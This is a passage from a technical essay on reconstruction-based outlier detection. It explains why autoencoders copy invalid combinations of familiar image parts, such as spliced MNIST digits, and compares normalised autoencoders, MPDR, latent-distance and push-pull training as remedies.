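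They conclude that the low-level features of these outliers, such as edges, are normal, and only their higher-level features are unusual. This explanation is close to composition, but with much smaller parts. If edges were all that mattered, an unfamiliar character would be as easy to copy as a chimera. But the autoencoder copies chimeras better than Omniglot characters, so larger familiar shapes also seem to help. The two sets differ in other ways, such as ink, so this comparison is only suggestive.

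The energy model detects chimeras with an AUC of 0.948, but its average on held-out digits is no better than the autoencoder's, and for held-out 9s it gets only 0.522. If it had learned which parts belong together, we might expect it to do better on the 9s. The 9s lack the blank bands and cut strokes left by cutting images apart, so the energy model may be detecting those marks in the chimeras. The same could be true of any method that does well on these two test sets.

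### A test that would separate the causes

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Five comparisons would cover most of the explanations:

| Images to compare | What a difference in error would measure |
|---|---|
| Whole digits, with and without a blank band | The band and the cut strokes |
| Whole 3s, and the top of one 3 joined to the bottom of another without a band | Splicing itself |
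| Splices of the same class and of different classes, all without a band | The invalid combination |
| Splices with a familiar part and with an unfamiliar part, matched for ink | The familiarity of the parts |
| Unseen combinations that a rule allows and unseen combinations that it forbids | The rule, as opposed to mere novelty |

Without a band, the strokes of the two halves should meet. The experimenter could choose pairs whose strokes cross the middle row at about the same place and with about the same thickness. Some of these splices would look like real digits, such as the loop of a 9 on the stem of a 7, so people would have to remove any they could read as a digit.

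For the fourth comparison, the experimenter could leave out of training all 8s and 9s, and any other digit with a closed loop at the top. The loop of a 9 joined to the bottom of a 3 would then include an unfamiliar part, drawn with the same kind of pen as everything else. The top of a 7 joined to the bottom of the same 3 would have only familiar parts. Castro and colleagues' measurements of stroke length and thickness would help match pairs with equal ink. Their software can also break the strokes of a normal digit, which would be another way to check the effect of cuts.

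MNIST has no natural examples for the last comparison because it has no defined rule for which halves may go together, but an artificial rule would work. Each image could contain two small digits, one above the other, which must be both even or both odd. Training would leave out some permitted pairs, such as 2 above 6, and the test would compare these with forbidden pairs, such as 2 above 5. An autoencoder that copies parts regardless of the rule should have similar errors on both.

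If composition is the cause, the third comparison should show little difference and the fourth a large one. If ink or general copying were the whole explanation, both differences should be small. They should also be small if edges were the only parts that mattered, since a loop has ordinary edges. A large difference in the third comparison would mean that the network reacts to invalid combinations, so the weak detection of chimeras would need another explanation.

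All of this would need repeating with perhaps ten random seeds and at least two latent dimensions, such as 8 and 32. Ten thousand test images give a precise AUC for one trained network, but they don't show whether a network trained with another seed would behave the same way. Every network should receive the same test images, so that the experimenter can calculate each difference within a network before averaging over the seeds.

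## Why does the same ability help generalisation and harm rejection?

A network that recombines familiar parts can handle new combinations without training on each one, which is useful when those combinations are valid. But an outlier detector must reject invalid combinations, and the training images often don't show which ones are invalid.

With ten tops and ten bottoms, a network that learns the 20 parts separately can reconstruct all 100 pairs after training on as few as 19 of them, as in the linear example. This advantage grows quickly with the number of parts per image. Images with six parts, each in ten versions, have a million combinations but only 60 part versions to learn.

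Yoon and colleagues write that processing images part by part helps a model generalise, but that a detector based on reconstruction error should not generalise to outliers. For the first point they cite *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), a study of language.

### Tests that reward recombination

Keysers and colleagues trained networks to translate English questions into database queries, then tested them on questions that combined the same elements in new ways. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Three types of network scored 97% to 99% when the questions were split at random, but only 15% to 19% when the combinations in training and testing were as different as possible. These results are better evidence that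 recombination is hard to learn than that networks do it naturally. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) later reached 95% on the difficult splits by prompting a large language model to work through each question in smaller pieces.

This benchmark does not penalise a network for accepting every combination. Keysers and colleagues removed questions that no database entry could satisfy, along with other unnatural ones, and did not require the networks to recognise such questions.

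Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues made the same choice for images in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), where every combination of features was valid by design. A network might train on small hearts and large squares, then have to identify the size and shape of large hearts and small squares. More than 2,000 trained models all struggled with such tests.

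*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to the half digits and chimeras. Each layer of a vector network stores a library of small components. For each input, the network finds a few components that together reconstruct it and combines them into a weight matrix for that input alone. Pokel and Grewe trained the network on single MNIST digits and tested it on sums and differences of digits, overlays of several digits, and corrupted digits. In the hardest tests, its reconstruction error was about a tenth that of comparable autoencoders.

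They count this as a success, but the test images, like the chimeras, are composites of familiar digits that never occur in MNIST. If reconstruction error were the outlier score, the network with the lowest error on these images would be the worst at detecting them.

Their experiment with one-dimensional signals shows this reversal in numbers. The networks trained on single functions, such as a sine wave or a bump, and then had to reproduce combinations of them. The mean squared errors were:

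| Network | Single functions | Sums of functions | Nested combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.00019 | 0.337 | 0.430 |
| Transformer | 0.00002 | 0.00027 | 0.0015 |
| Vector network, three layers | 0.00010 | 0.00017 | 0.0042 |

The autoencoder's error is about 1,800 times higher on sums than on single functions, while the vector network's is only 1.8 times higher. If single functions were normal and sums were outliers, the autoencoder would probably detect the outliers much better than the vector network, although average errors don't determine an AUC.

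This autoencoder copied new combinations badly, unlike the one Yoon and colleagues tested on half digits. This may be because adding two signals changes the values almost everywhere, whereas joining two digits leaves the strokes of each part intact.

Pokel and Grewe also repeated the experiment by Liang and colleagues in which networks draw a blurred dot at given coordinates. When the input was the full image instead of the coordinates, every model reproduced the new combinations with an error of about 0.00001. Pokel and Grewe call this version trivial because "composition reduces to autoencoding". The result supports the earlier inference that copying an unfamiliar combination is much easier than drawing it from labels. This version is the relevant one for outlier detection by reconstruction error, because there the autoencoder also receives the full image.

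### What part-by-part scoring leaves out

Suppose normal images contain only the ten matching pairs, all equally common. Each matching pair then has a joint probability $p(t,b)$ of 0.1, and each of the 90 mismatched pairs has a probability of 0. Every top appears in a tenth of the images, and so does every bottom. A model that learns only how common each part is would multiply the two frequencies:

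$$p(t)\,p(b) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

It gives this value to all 100 pairs, so 90% of its total probability goes to pairs that never occur. Its AUC for detecting mismatched pairs is 0.5.

The log ratio of the two probabilities measures what this model ignores:

$$r(t,b) = \log \frac{p(t,b)}{p(t)\,p(b)}$$

For a matching pair, $r = \log(0.1/0.01) = \log 10$, or about 2.3. For a mismatched pair, $r$ is $\log 0$, or minus infinity. If all 100 pairs were equally common, the joint probability would also be 0.01, every log ratio would be 0, and scoring the parts separately would lose no information.

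Rearranging the definition gives a score with one term for each part and one for the combination:

$$-\log p(t,b) = -\log p(t) - \log p(b) - r(t,b)$$

The earlier formula for reconstruction error had the same form, with the extra term $h$ in place of $-r(t,b)$. The comparison is loose because reconstruction error isn't a log probability. But a perfect score would add an infinite penalty for a mismatch, while the rough estimates of $h$ for chimeras were only about as large as the error on one ordinary digit.

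Choosing better scores for the parts can't fix this. Suppose a detector adds a score for the top to a score for the bottom and accepts the image if the total is at most $\tau$. If it accepts $[0|0]$ and $[1|1]$, their totals add up to at most $2\tau$. The swapped images $[0|1]$ and $[1|0]$ use the same four scores, so their totals also add up to at most $2\tau$. At least one of those totals must be $\tau$ or less, so the detector accepts that image too. The same argument applies to each of the 45 ways to choose two digits. A detector of this kind that accepts all ten matching pairs must therefore accept at least 45 of the 90 mismatched ones.

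### Two rules that fit the same 19 pairs

Even a detector that scores whole combinations needs a way to distinguish valid ones from invalid ones. The 19 training pairs in the linear example fit a rule under which all 100 pairs are normal and 81 happen to be missing from the training set. They also fit a rule under which only those 19 pairs are normal.

| True rule | Accept all unseen pairs | Reject all unseen pairs |
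|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs are normal | No mistakes | False alarms on 81 normal pairs |
| Only the 19 observed pairs are normal | 81 missed outliers | No mistakes |

Estimating the log ratio from counts can't separate forbidden pairs from those that are only missing, because every unseen pair has a count of zero and therefore an estimated log ratio of minus infinity. The linear autoencoder with 19 latent numbers accepts all 81 unseen pairs because it is linear, not because of any evidence that they are valid.

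One reply is that pairs missing from a large sample are evidence about the rule. If all 100 pairs were equally common, the chance that 100 random images would all fall within these 19 pairs is $0.19^{100}$, or about $10^{-72}$. There are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 19 pairs out of 100, so the chance that the images would all fall within *any* such set is still below $10^{-50}$. 100 images would therefore be enough to reject the first rule if it makes all pairs equally common.

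This reply is correct if every valid pair is reasonably common. If a valid pair makes up a fraction $q$ of normal images, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent images is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

In a training set of 60,000 images, a pair that occurs once in 20,000 images has a 5% chance of being absent, and one that occurs once in 100,000 has a 55% chance. Absence is good evidence that a pair is rare, but much weaker evidence that it is invalid. Rejecting rare pairs causes few false alarms as long as future images come from the same source as the training images.

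That condition fails when the training set is selective. Schott and colleagues deliberately left large hearts out of training, and adding more small hearts would not have shown that large ones are valid. Similarly, a factory that photographs its products for one month may record only the variants it made that month.

The parts of real images also combine in far too many ways for a sample to cover. If an image had ten parts, each with ten versions, there would be ten billion combinations, and 60,000 images could include at most 0.0006% of them. If all the combinations were valid and equally common, a detector that rejected every combination missing from the sample would reject nearly every new normal image. A useful detector therefore has to accept some combinations that were not in the sample.

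### When outlier detection is learnable

Learning theory gives a more general answer about what large samples can achieve. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines outlier detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and outlier distributions under consideration.

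They prove that if we assume only that normal data and outliers don't overlap, detectors based on fully connected networks can meet this standard if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The toy example has 100 possible inputs, so a large enough sample shows which ones are normal. The number of possible MNIST images is also finite, but with 256 grey levels and 784 pixels, it is about $10^{1888}$.

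Fang and colleagues also show that, for a finite set of inputs and a single normal class, the detector must be able to represent almost every way of dividing the inputs into normal ones and outliers. A detector that adds up part scores fails this condition, because it can't accept the ten matching pairs and reject all the others.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger negative result for continuous inputs. It applies to any detector, even when the necessary sample size can depend on the distribution. Knowing that normal data and outliers don't overlap isn't enough to guarantee accurate detection, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. If a fraction $\alpha$ of test inputs are outliers, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With 10% outliers, this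 limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

Their positive results all add an assumption. Suppose we know that every outlier is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible normal input. Then a detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example never misses an outlier, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training sample grows.

This helps little with invalid combinations, which can be very close to normal images. In the one-hot code, the mismatched image $[0|2]$ differs from each of the normal images $[0|0]$ and $[2|2]$ in two places, so it is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, from each. The two normal images differ in four places, so they are farther from each other, at a distance of 2. To reject the mismatched image, the detector must use a radius below 1.4, but then it accepts a normal pair only if that exact pair was in the training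 data.

Another positive result assumes that normal data have a density and fill a convex region, so the detector can accept everything inside the convex hull of the training data. Digits violate this assumption, since the average of a 0 and a 1 is usually not a digit. Such a detector would also reject every ordinary MNIST test image, since Yousefzadeh found that they all lie outside the hull.

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a cautious detector for any set of assumptions, which accepts an input only if it is normal under every possibility that fits the sample. If both rules for the 19 pairs are possible, the detector accepts only those 19. It misses no outliers, but if all 100 pairs are normal and equally common, it wrongly flags 81% of normal images.

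### Guessing which unseen pairs are plausible

In *compositional zero-shot recognition*, a network must label a photograph with a state and an object, such as "wet dog", even if that pair is missing from the training set. MIT-States, a standard dataset for this task, has 115 states and 245 objects, which make 28,175 possible pairs. When testing a network, researchers usually limit its choices to 1,662 of these pairs, which excludes most of the implausible ones.

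Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021), in *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, allowed all 28,175. The best accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 25.2% to 7.0% for SymNet, an earlier method, and from 24.6% to 10.0% for their own. Their method estimates how feasible each unseen pair is by assuming that similar objects can be in similar states. For a state $s$ and an object $o$, one part of the score is

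$$\rho_{\text{obj}}(s,o) = \max_{\hat{o}\ \text{seen with}\ s} \cos\big(\varphi(o), \varphi(\hat{o})\big)$$

where $\varphi$ turns each object into a list of numbers and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. If the training set has wet dogs but no wet cats, "wet cat" gets a high score because cats resemble dogs. A second part compares states in the same way, and the method averages the two.

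When Mancini and colleagues excluded pairs with low scores in a simpler version of their network, accuracy on unseen pairs in the validation set rose from 6.0% to 8.1%. But they warn that a strict cutoff can exclude valid pairs. For example, tomatoes can be wet even though they don't resemble dogs. Later researchers have continued to filter pairs. Some use linguistic information and others use the pairs seen in training, according to *Distilled Reverse Attention Network for Open-world Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2023).

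The scores of Mancini and colleagues also draw on information from outside the photographs, because $\varphi$ starts from word representations learned from text.

Recognition is easier than outlier detection in one respect, because every test photograph shows a pair that exists. Ruling out impossible pairs such as "ripe dog" can therefore only help the network choose the right label. The test doesn't measure whether the network would reject a picture of an impossible pair. Without an option to reject, the network would have to give such a picture some other label.

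The similarity assumption would work for some digits, such as a 9 made from the loop of a 9 and the stem of a 7. It would fail for the parity rule proposed earlier, which requires the two digits in an image to be both even or both odd, because a 5 can look much like a 6. If the training set contained neither 2 above 6 nor 2 above 5, a detector would need the rule, or some other basis for grouping 6 with 2, to accept only 2 above 6.

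## Can an autoencoder be trained to refuse invalid combinations?

An autoencoder can largely be trained to reconstruct invalid combinations poorly. If training raises the error on outliers that the network copies well, reconstruction error separates half digits and joined digits from normal ones almost perfectly. The same methods still work less well on held-out 9s. Restricting the latent vector is simpler but helps less, because a restricted code can often still represent new combinations of familiar parts.

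### Restricting the code

A smaller latent space prevents recombination only if normal images rarely mix their parts. In the linear example, it works for the ten matching pairs. With the 19 connected pairs, a latent space too small to copy every unseen pair is also too small to copy every normal pair.

The best size also depends on what is normal. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and treated the other nine as outliers. These are some of the AUCs for reconstruction error:

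| Normal digit | 2 latent numbers | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.696 |

When 1s are normal, most outliers have more ink than the normal digits, which may be why the size of the latent vector makes no difference. The experiments also included latent vectors of up to 798 numbers, but the layer before the latent vector outputs only 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 numbers, so vectors larger than that can't hold any more information.

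Another approach, introduced by Gong and colleagues in 2019 as MemAE, is to give the network a memory of latent prototypes learned from normal data. MemAE replaces the encoder's output with a weighted combination of similar prototypes, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that combination alone. The network can still recombine parts if each prototype describes a region, because it can use a prototype from a 3 for the top of the image and one from a 7 for the bottom. It has no prototype for such a chimera if each prototype describes a whole digit and the network uses only one at a time.

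When a memory stores whole digits, a normal digit may not resemble any of its prototypes. Yoon and colleagues warn that MemAE can have large errors on inliers for this reason, but they couldn't test it on held-out digits because its training code hadn't been released. Yamaç and colleagues list an average AUC of 0.585 for MemAE and 0.690 for a plain autoencoder when one class of CIFAR-10 photographs is treated as normal, so the memory doesn't reliably help there either.

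Yoon and colleagues tested a *VQ-VAE* instead of MemAE. It replaces each latent vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, which makes the number of possible codes finite but doesn't stop recombination. If one position in the code can represent any of ten tops and another any of ten bottoms, the code can still represent all 100 pairs. The VQ-VAE's average AUC on held-out digits was 0.736, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder. It raised the AUC for 7s from 0.542 to 0.643 but lowered it for 8s from 0.902 to 0.816.

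A variational autoencoder did better, with an average AUC of 0.839. Its training adds random noise to the latent vectors and penalises vectors that are far from a standard bell curve, which leaves less room for fine detail. This improvement takes little extra work, but the AUC is still only 0.721 for 9s and 0.391 for 1s.

### Measuring distance in the latent space

Instead of changing how the network copies images, a detector can also check whether the latent vector is unusual. Denouden and colleagues use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a latent vector $z$ is from the mean $\mu$ of the training codes, allowing for how the codes vary:

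$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each latent number varies and which ones vary together. They add this distance to the reconstruction error after dividing each by its standard deviation on normal validation images.

At the latent dimension at which reconstruction error worked best, the combined score improved the AUC for eight of the ten digits. For example, the AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 when 3s were normal, but it fell from 0.920 to 0.802 when 5s were normal. The largest gains came with long latent vectors. For 2s with a latent vector of 64 numbers, the AUC rose from 0.696 to 0.937.

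Latent distance can detect invalid combinations that have no reconstruction error. In the linear example, suppose the 19 training pairs are equally common and distance is measured within the 18 dimensions in which their codes vary. Every training pair has a squared distance of 18 from the mean. An unseen pair built by adding and subtracting $k$ training images has a squared distance of $19k - 1$. This is 56 for $[0|2]$, which takes three images, and 94 for $[2|0]$, which takes five. A threshold of 30 on squared distance would flag all 81 unseen pairs, even though the autoencoder copies them perfectly.

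That would be a mistake if the 81 pairs were valid, because the distance depends only on which pairs occurred in training. The gap also shrinks as the training set covers more combinations. If 99 of the 100 pairs are equally common and one is missing, the missing pair has a squared distance of about 22, while the others have about 18 or 19. With real digits, ordinary variation in handwriting could easily hide this difference.

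Denouden and colleagues treated only one digit as normal at a time and left the case of several normal classes to future work. With several classes, the mean of all the codes might be in a gap between the classes, and an outlier whose code was in that gap would have a very small distance from the mean.

### Raising the error on generated images

Yoon and colleagues' *normalised autoencoder* directly addresses what the ordinary training loss leaves out. It has the same encoder and decoder as a plain autoencoder, but it turns the reconstruction error into a probability density:

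$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\exp(-l_\theta(x)/T)}{\Omega_\theta}, \qquad \Omega_\theta = \int \exp(-l_\theta(x)/T)\,dx$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $T$ is a constant called the temperature. Images with low error have high density. Dividing by $\Omega_\theta$ makes the density integrate to one, so low error on outliers leaves less probability for normal images.

Training maximises the likelihood of the normal images, which is the same as minimising

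$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[l_\theta(x)] + \log \Omega_\theta$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction loss, up to the constant $T$. The second term penalizes low error anywhere in the space of images.

Suppose the 100 pairs of tops and bottoms are the only possible images, the ten matching pairs are normal, and $T = 1$. An autoencoder that copies everything perfectly has a reconstruction loss of 0, but $\Omega$ is 100, so the full loss is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. If the error on each of the 90 mismatched pairs rises to 5 while the matching pairs are still copied perfectly, $\Omega$ falls to $10 + 90e^{-5}$, or about 10.6, and the full loss falls to about 2.4. The reconstruction loss is 0 in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the $\log \Omega$ term.

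Real images are far too numerous to add up in this way, but training needs only the gradient. Differentiating $\log \Omega_\theta$ gives an average over images drawn from the model's own density, so the full gradient is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\nabla_\theta l_\theta(x)] - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta l_\theta(x')]$$

Following this gradient downhill lowers the error on training images $x$ and raises it on generated images $x'$, the *negative samples*. In the example with 100 pairs, nine out of ten negative samples are mismatched at first because the network copies all pairs equally well. The two terms cancel once the model generates images with the same probabilities as the training data.

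### How the sampler finds a well-copied outlier

The method generates a negative sample by searching for images with low reconstruction error. The search has two stages, and both take small steps towards lower error, adding a little random noise at every step.

1. The first chain moves through the latent space. It usually starts from a code saved from an earlier search, but 5% of the time it starts from a random code. For MNIST it takes 10 steps towards codes $z$ for which $l(D(z))$ is low, meaning that the decoder's output is itself easy to copy.
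2. The decoder turns the final code into an image. A second chain then takes 50 steps through the space of pixels, again towards lower error. The image at the end is the negative sample.

Suppose the autoencoder copies a chimera $x^*$ perfectly, and let $z^* = E(x^*)$ be its code. Then $D(z^*) = x^*$, so $l(D(z^*)) = l(x^*) = 0$, and $z^*$ is one of the points that attract the first chain. If the chain reaches $z^*$, the chimera becomes a negative sample, and the next update raises the chimera's reconstruction error. Similar chimeras should also become harder to copy, because the same weights process them all.

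But the sampler may not reach it. Many other codes also have low error, and a chain of 10 steps can explore only a few of them. The starting point matters a great deal in practice. Contrastive divergence, a common method that starts from training images, gave an average AUC of 0.679 on held-out digits. Another common method, which continues earlier chains through pixel space, gave 0.682. Both are barely better than the plain autoencoder's 0.677, while the two-stage search averaged 0.955.

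Yoon and colleagues also looked at the negative samples. At the start of this training, the samples did not look much like digits, and the researchers suggest that they may have had lower errors than real digits. The samples came to resemble digits as training went on, as expected if training gradually removes the outliers that are easiest to copy.

### What normalisation achieves

These are the AUCs for networks with the same architecture:

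| Outliers | Plain autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Half digits | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| Joined digits | 0.761 | 0.992 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.885 | 0.995 |
| Held-out 1s | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| Held-out 9s | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| Held-out digits, average | 0.677 | 0.955 |

Under the same rough bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.992 means catching about 96% of chimeras when 5% of normal digits cause a false alarm. The plain autoencoder would catch about 26%. The results for held-out digits are more convincing, because those images have no blank bands or cut strokes that could make them easier to detect.

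The method also helps with photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.175 to 0.920, and for plain grey images from 0.006 to 0.963. The paper's explanation is that the decoder can usually produce simple images, so the sampler finds them and training raises their error.

The latent dimension still matters. For held-out 9s, the normalised autoencoder had these AUCs:

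| Latent dimension | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.591 | 0.550 | 0.723 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.732 |

The normalised autoencoder beats the best plain autoencoder, which reached 0.825, when it has 16 to 128 latent numbers, but with 2, 4 or 8 it does worse than a plain autoencoder of the same size. Normalisation therefore makes the number of latent numbers easier to choose, but it still has to be chosen.

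The authors also changed parts of the training procedure, again with 9s held out:

| Training procedure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard: 10 latent steps, with saved codes | 0.957 |
| 10 latent steps, without saved codes | 0.936 |
| 50 latent steps, without saved codes | 0.952 |
| No latent steps and no saved codes | 0.839 |
| Standard, but without a spherical latent space | 0.662 |

In the standard version, the encoder divides each latent vector by its length, which places every code on the surface of a sphere. Because this surface is finite, the sampler can draw starting points evenly across it, which would be impossible in an unbounded latent space. The differences among the top three rows are too small to mean much, since the AUC for the same digit varies from 0.926 to 0.957 across the paper's experiments.

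Ordinary autoencoder training beforehand was also essential, because the sampler depends on a decoder that already produces reasonable images. The AUC was 0.945 after 50 epochs of this training and 0.552 without it.

Normalised training is slow because every negative sample takes dozens of steps, and each step requires several passes through the network. One epoch on MNIST took 10 minutes on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, so the usual 50 epochs would take more than eight hours. Checking a new image after training is as fast as with a plain autoencoder.

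Normalisation gives the network no information about which unseen combinations are valid. If the training set contains only the 19 connected pairs, a perfectly trained normalised autoencoder assigns zero probability to the other 81, whether a rule forbids them or they are merely missing. Real networks generalise to new handwriting because training is imperfect and similar images share weights, but the loss doesn't reward accepting a valid new combination.

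### The held-out 9s remain hard

Yoon and colleagues returned to the problem in 2023 with *Manifold Projection-Diffusion Recovery*, or MPDR. Its sampler searches near each training image instead of trying to cover the whole space. A separate, fixed autoencoder encodes a training image, and the method adds noise to the code to get $\tilde z$. It then generates a negative sample from

$$p_\theta(x \mid \tilde z) \propto \exp\left(-l_\theta(x) - \frac{\|\tilde z - E_0(x)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

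where $E_0$ is the fixed encoder and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. The first term favours images that the detector copies well, and the second favours images with a code close to $\tilde z$. Training then raises the error on this negative sample and lowers it on the original image.

Noise in the latent space can change a digit's shape, whereas noise in the pixels mostly adds speckle. If some latent numbers describe the top of a digit and others the bottom, changing only some of them could produce the kind of invalid combination that training needs to cover. The search is also shorter than before, with five steps in the latent space and five in pixel space.

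MPDR can train either an autoencoder or a network that outputs a single score. The AUPRs for held-out digits were:

| Held-out digit | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.789 | 0.441 |
| MPDR, single score | 0.764 | 0.823 | 0.741 | 0.857 | 0.478 |
| MPDR, reconstruction error | 0.844 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.569 |

MPDR's AUPR of 0.569 for 9s is much higher than the plain autoencoder's 0.113, but it is still MPDR's worst result among these digits. Suppose 9s make up a tenth of the test images, and the scores for 9s and for the other images follow bell curves of equal width. If a detector with this AUPR is set to catch half of the 9s, roughly four in ten of its alarms will be false.

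The normalised autoencoder's AUPR of 0.441 is also lower than the roughly 0.7 that its earlier AUC of 0.934 would imply under the same assumptions. Either the scores are far from bell-shaped or the network in the later comparison was worse. The later paper measures variation over the last ten epochs of training, not over separate runs, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

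MPDR is also sensitive to the choice of fixed autoencoder. Using several autoencoders with different latent dimensions partly addresses this, although the experiment on held-out digits used just one. In the experiments, MPDR helped most when the plain autoencoder detected outliers badly, and often added little when the autoencoder already did well.

*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) trains an energy model and an autoencoder together. To find negative samples, the method takes ten steps towards lower energy, passes the result through the autoencoder, and takes ten more steps. The energy model trains on these samples as usual, and the autoencoder learns to copy them while keeping the energy of its copies low.

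The three best runs had AUCs between 0.968 and 0.984, but Zemouri doesn't say what the outliers were, so we can't compare these results with the earlier ones. The most relevant evidence is from digits with missing regions. Hiding a vertical strip that covers half the image gave an average energy of 12.8, which fell to 1.8 after the method filled in the strip. A missing half seems to raise the energy clearly, although the mask itself might be responsible if its colour differs from the background. Zemouri didn't test held-out or joined digits.

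### Pushing copies away from altered images

Yamaç and colleagues avoid the search for negative samples by making altered images directly. Their *push-pull* training adds a perturbation $e$ to a normal image $x$, giving $\tilde x = x + e$. If $\hat x$ is the network's output for the altered image and $d$ is a distance, the loss is

$$d(\hat x, x) + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde x, x) - d(\hat x, \tilde x)\big)$$

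The first term pulls the output towards the original image. The second pushes it away from the altered image until the distance is at least $\alpha$ times the size of the alteration. Training also includes the ordinary reconstruction loss on unaltered images.

Suppose the altered image is at distance 2 from the original and $\alpha = 1$. If the network copies the altered image exactly, the pull term is 2 and the push term is 2, so the loss is 4. If it restores the original, both terms are 0. An output halfway between the two images has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2.

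If the push term is at most $\varepsilon$, the reconstruction error on that altered image is at least $\alpha\, d(\tilde x, x) - \varepsilon$, so a small push term guarantees a large error. But as Yamaç and colleagues point out, this guarantee covers only the perturbations sampled during training. An invalid combination unlike any of them can still have a low error.

They tested the method on MNIST with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits:

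| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, 9 latent numbers | 0.893 |
| Restoring altered images, without the push term | 0.895 |
| Push-pull | 0.897 |
| Push-pull, with a second autoencoder inside the latent space | 0.909 |
| The same, with masking and a sparsity penalty | 0.929 |

*Masking* hides part of the input during training, and the sparsity penalty favours codes with few active numbers. The improvement from 0.893 to 0.897 is no larger than the variation between the five training runs, so most of the total gain requires the second autoencoder and the other additions. But the second autoencoder doesn't help without push-pull, because it can copy the latent vectors it receives.

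The benefit was much larger when every digit except 1, 3 and 7 was normal, with the AUC rising from 0.704 for the plain autoencoder to 0.722 with push-pull and 0.816 with the second autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues link this gain to the 1s. In a separate analysis with 4, 5 and 7 as normal, they set a threshold on each error so that about 5% of normal digits would cause a false alarm. The image error flagged 12% of the 1s, while the latent-space error flagged 58%.

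The 9s were much harder, and both errors together missed 87% of them. The normal digits here include 4 and 7, which Yoon and colleagues suggest the network might combine into a 9. This result fits their explanation, but many 9s also look like a 4 or a 7. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the failure to the small pixel distance between such digits.

Push-pull can also work on alterations that were not in training. Yamaç and colleagues trained networks on high-quality photographs altered by blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression. The average AUC on photographs with rain rose from 0.440 for a plain autoencoder to 0.946 with push-pull, and on underwater photographs it rose from 0.295 to 0.967.

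Some of this apparent transfer may come from differences between the collections of photographs. The clean images in the rain and underwater tests came from DIV8K, a set of very high-resolution photographs, while the degraded ones came from elsewhere. The push-pull network's squared error on clean frames from another collection, GoPro, was about 11 times its error on clean DIV8K images. So it might also flag some clean photographs from other sources.

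The method also made copies of normal images less accurate. On clean frames from one video collection, its squared error was about 90 times that of the plain autoencoder. This did little harm to detection because the error on strongly blurred frames rose much more, but it would matter if accurate copies were also needed.

### Training on spliced images

If the guarantee covers only the alterations used in training, an obvious step is to train on invalid combinations. CutPaste, a 2021 method by Li and colleagues, does something similar with a classifier. It cuts a patch out of a normal image, pastes it elsewhere in the same image, and trains the classifier to tell altered images from originals. Push-pull training could use the same kind of splice as its perturbation.

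The pasted patch is a familiar part in the wrong place, but it often has visible edges. A network can detect the patch from those edges alone, without learning which parts belong together, so it might detect chimeras and still miss a 9. Training it to detect the wrong combinations themselves would require seamless splices, like those proposed earlier for testing the causes.

Even perfect splices cause a problem, because some of them are normal. In the linear example with 19 training pairs, if we replace the bottom of a random training pair with a different random bottom, about 10.5% of the results are other training pairs. The push term then raises the error on images that the ordinary loss trains the autoencoder to copy. Splices of real digits can also be normal.

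If the unseen pairs are valid too, nearly all the other splices are also wrongly used as negative examples. Training on splices therefore builds in the assumption that most new combinations are invalid. This assumption is reasonable when the user knows that parts must match, for example when each product in a factory has its own type of cap, but bad for a product whose parts customers can freely combine.

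The input also doesn't determine which part the network should change. The pair $[0|2]$ could be a $[0|0]$ with the wrong bottom or a $[2|2]$ with the wrong top. If both are equally likely, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the same half-strength blend that the linear autoencoder produced after training on matching pairs. This blend isn't a correct restoration, or even a normal image, but it differs enough from the input for a detector to flag the pair.

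### Using a diffusion model to reconstruct the image

A diffusion model can replace the autoencoder. The detector adds noise to the input image, uses the model to remove it step by step, and compares the result with the original. The model has to use what it learned about normal images to fill in whatever the noise erased.

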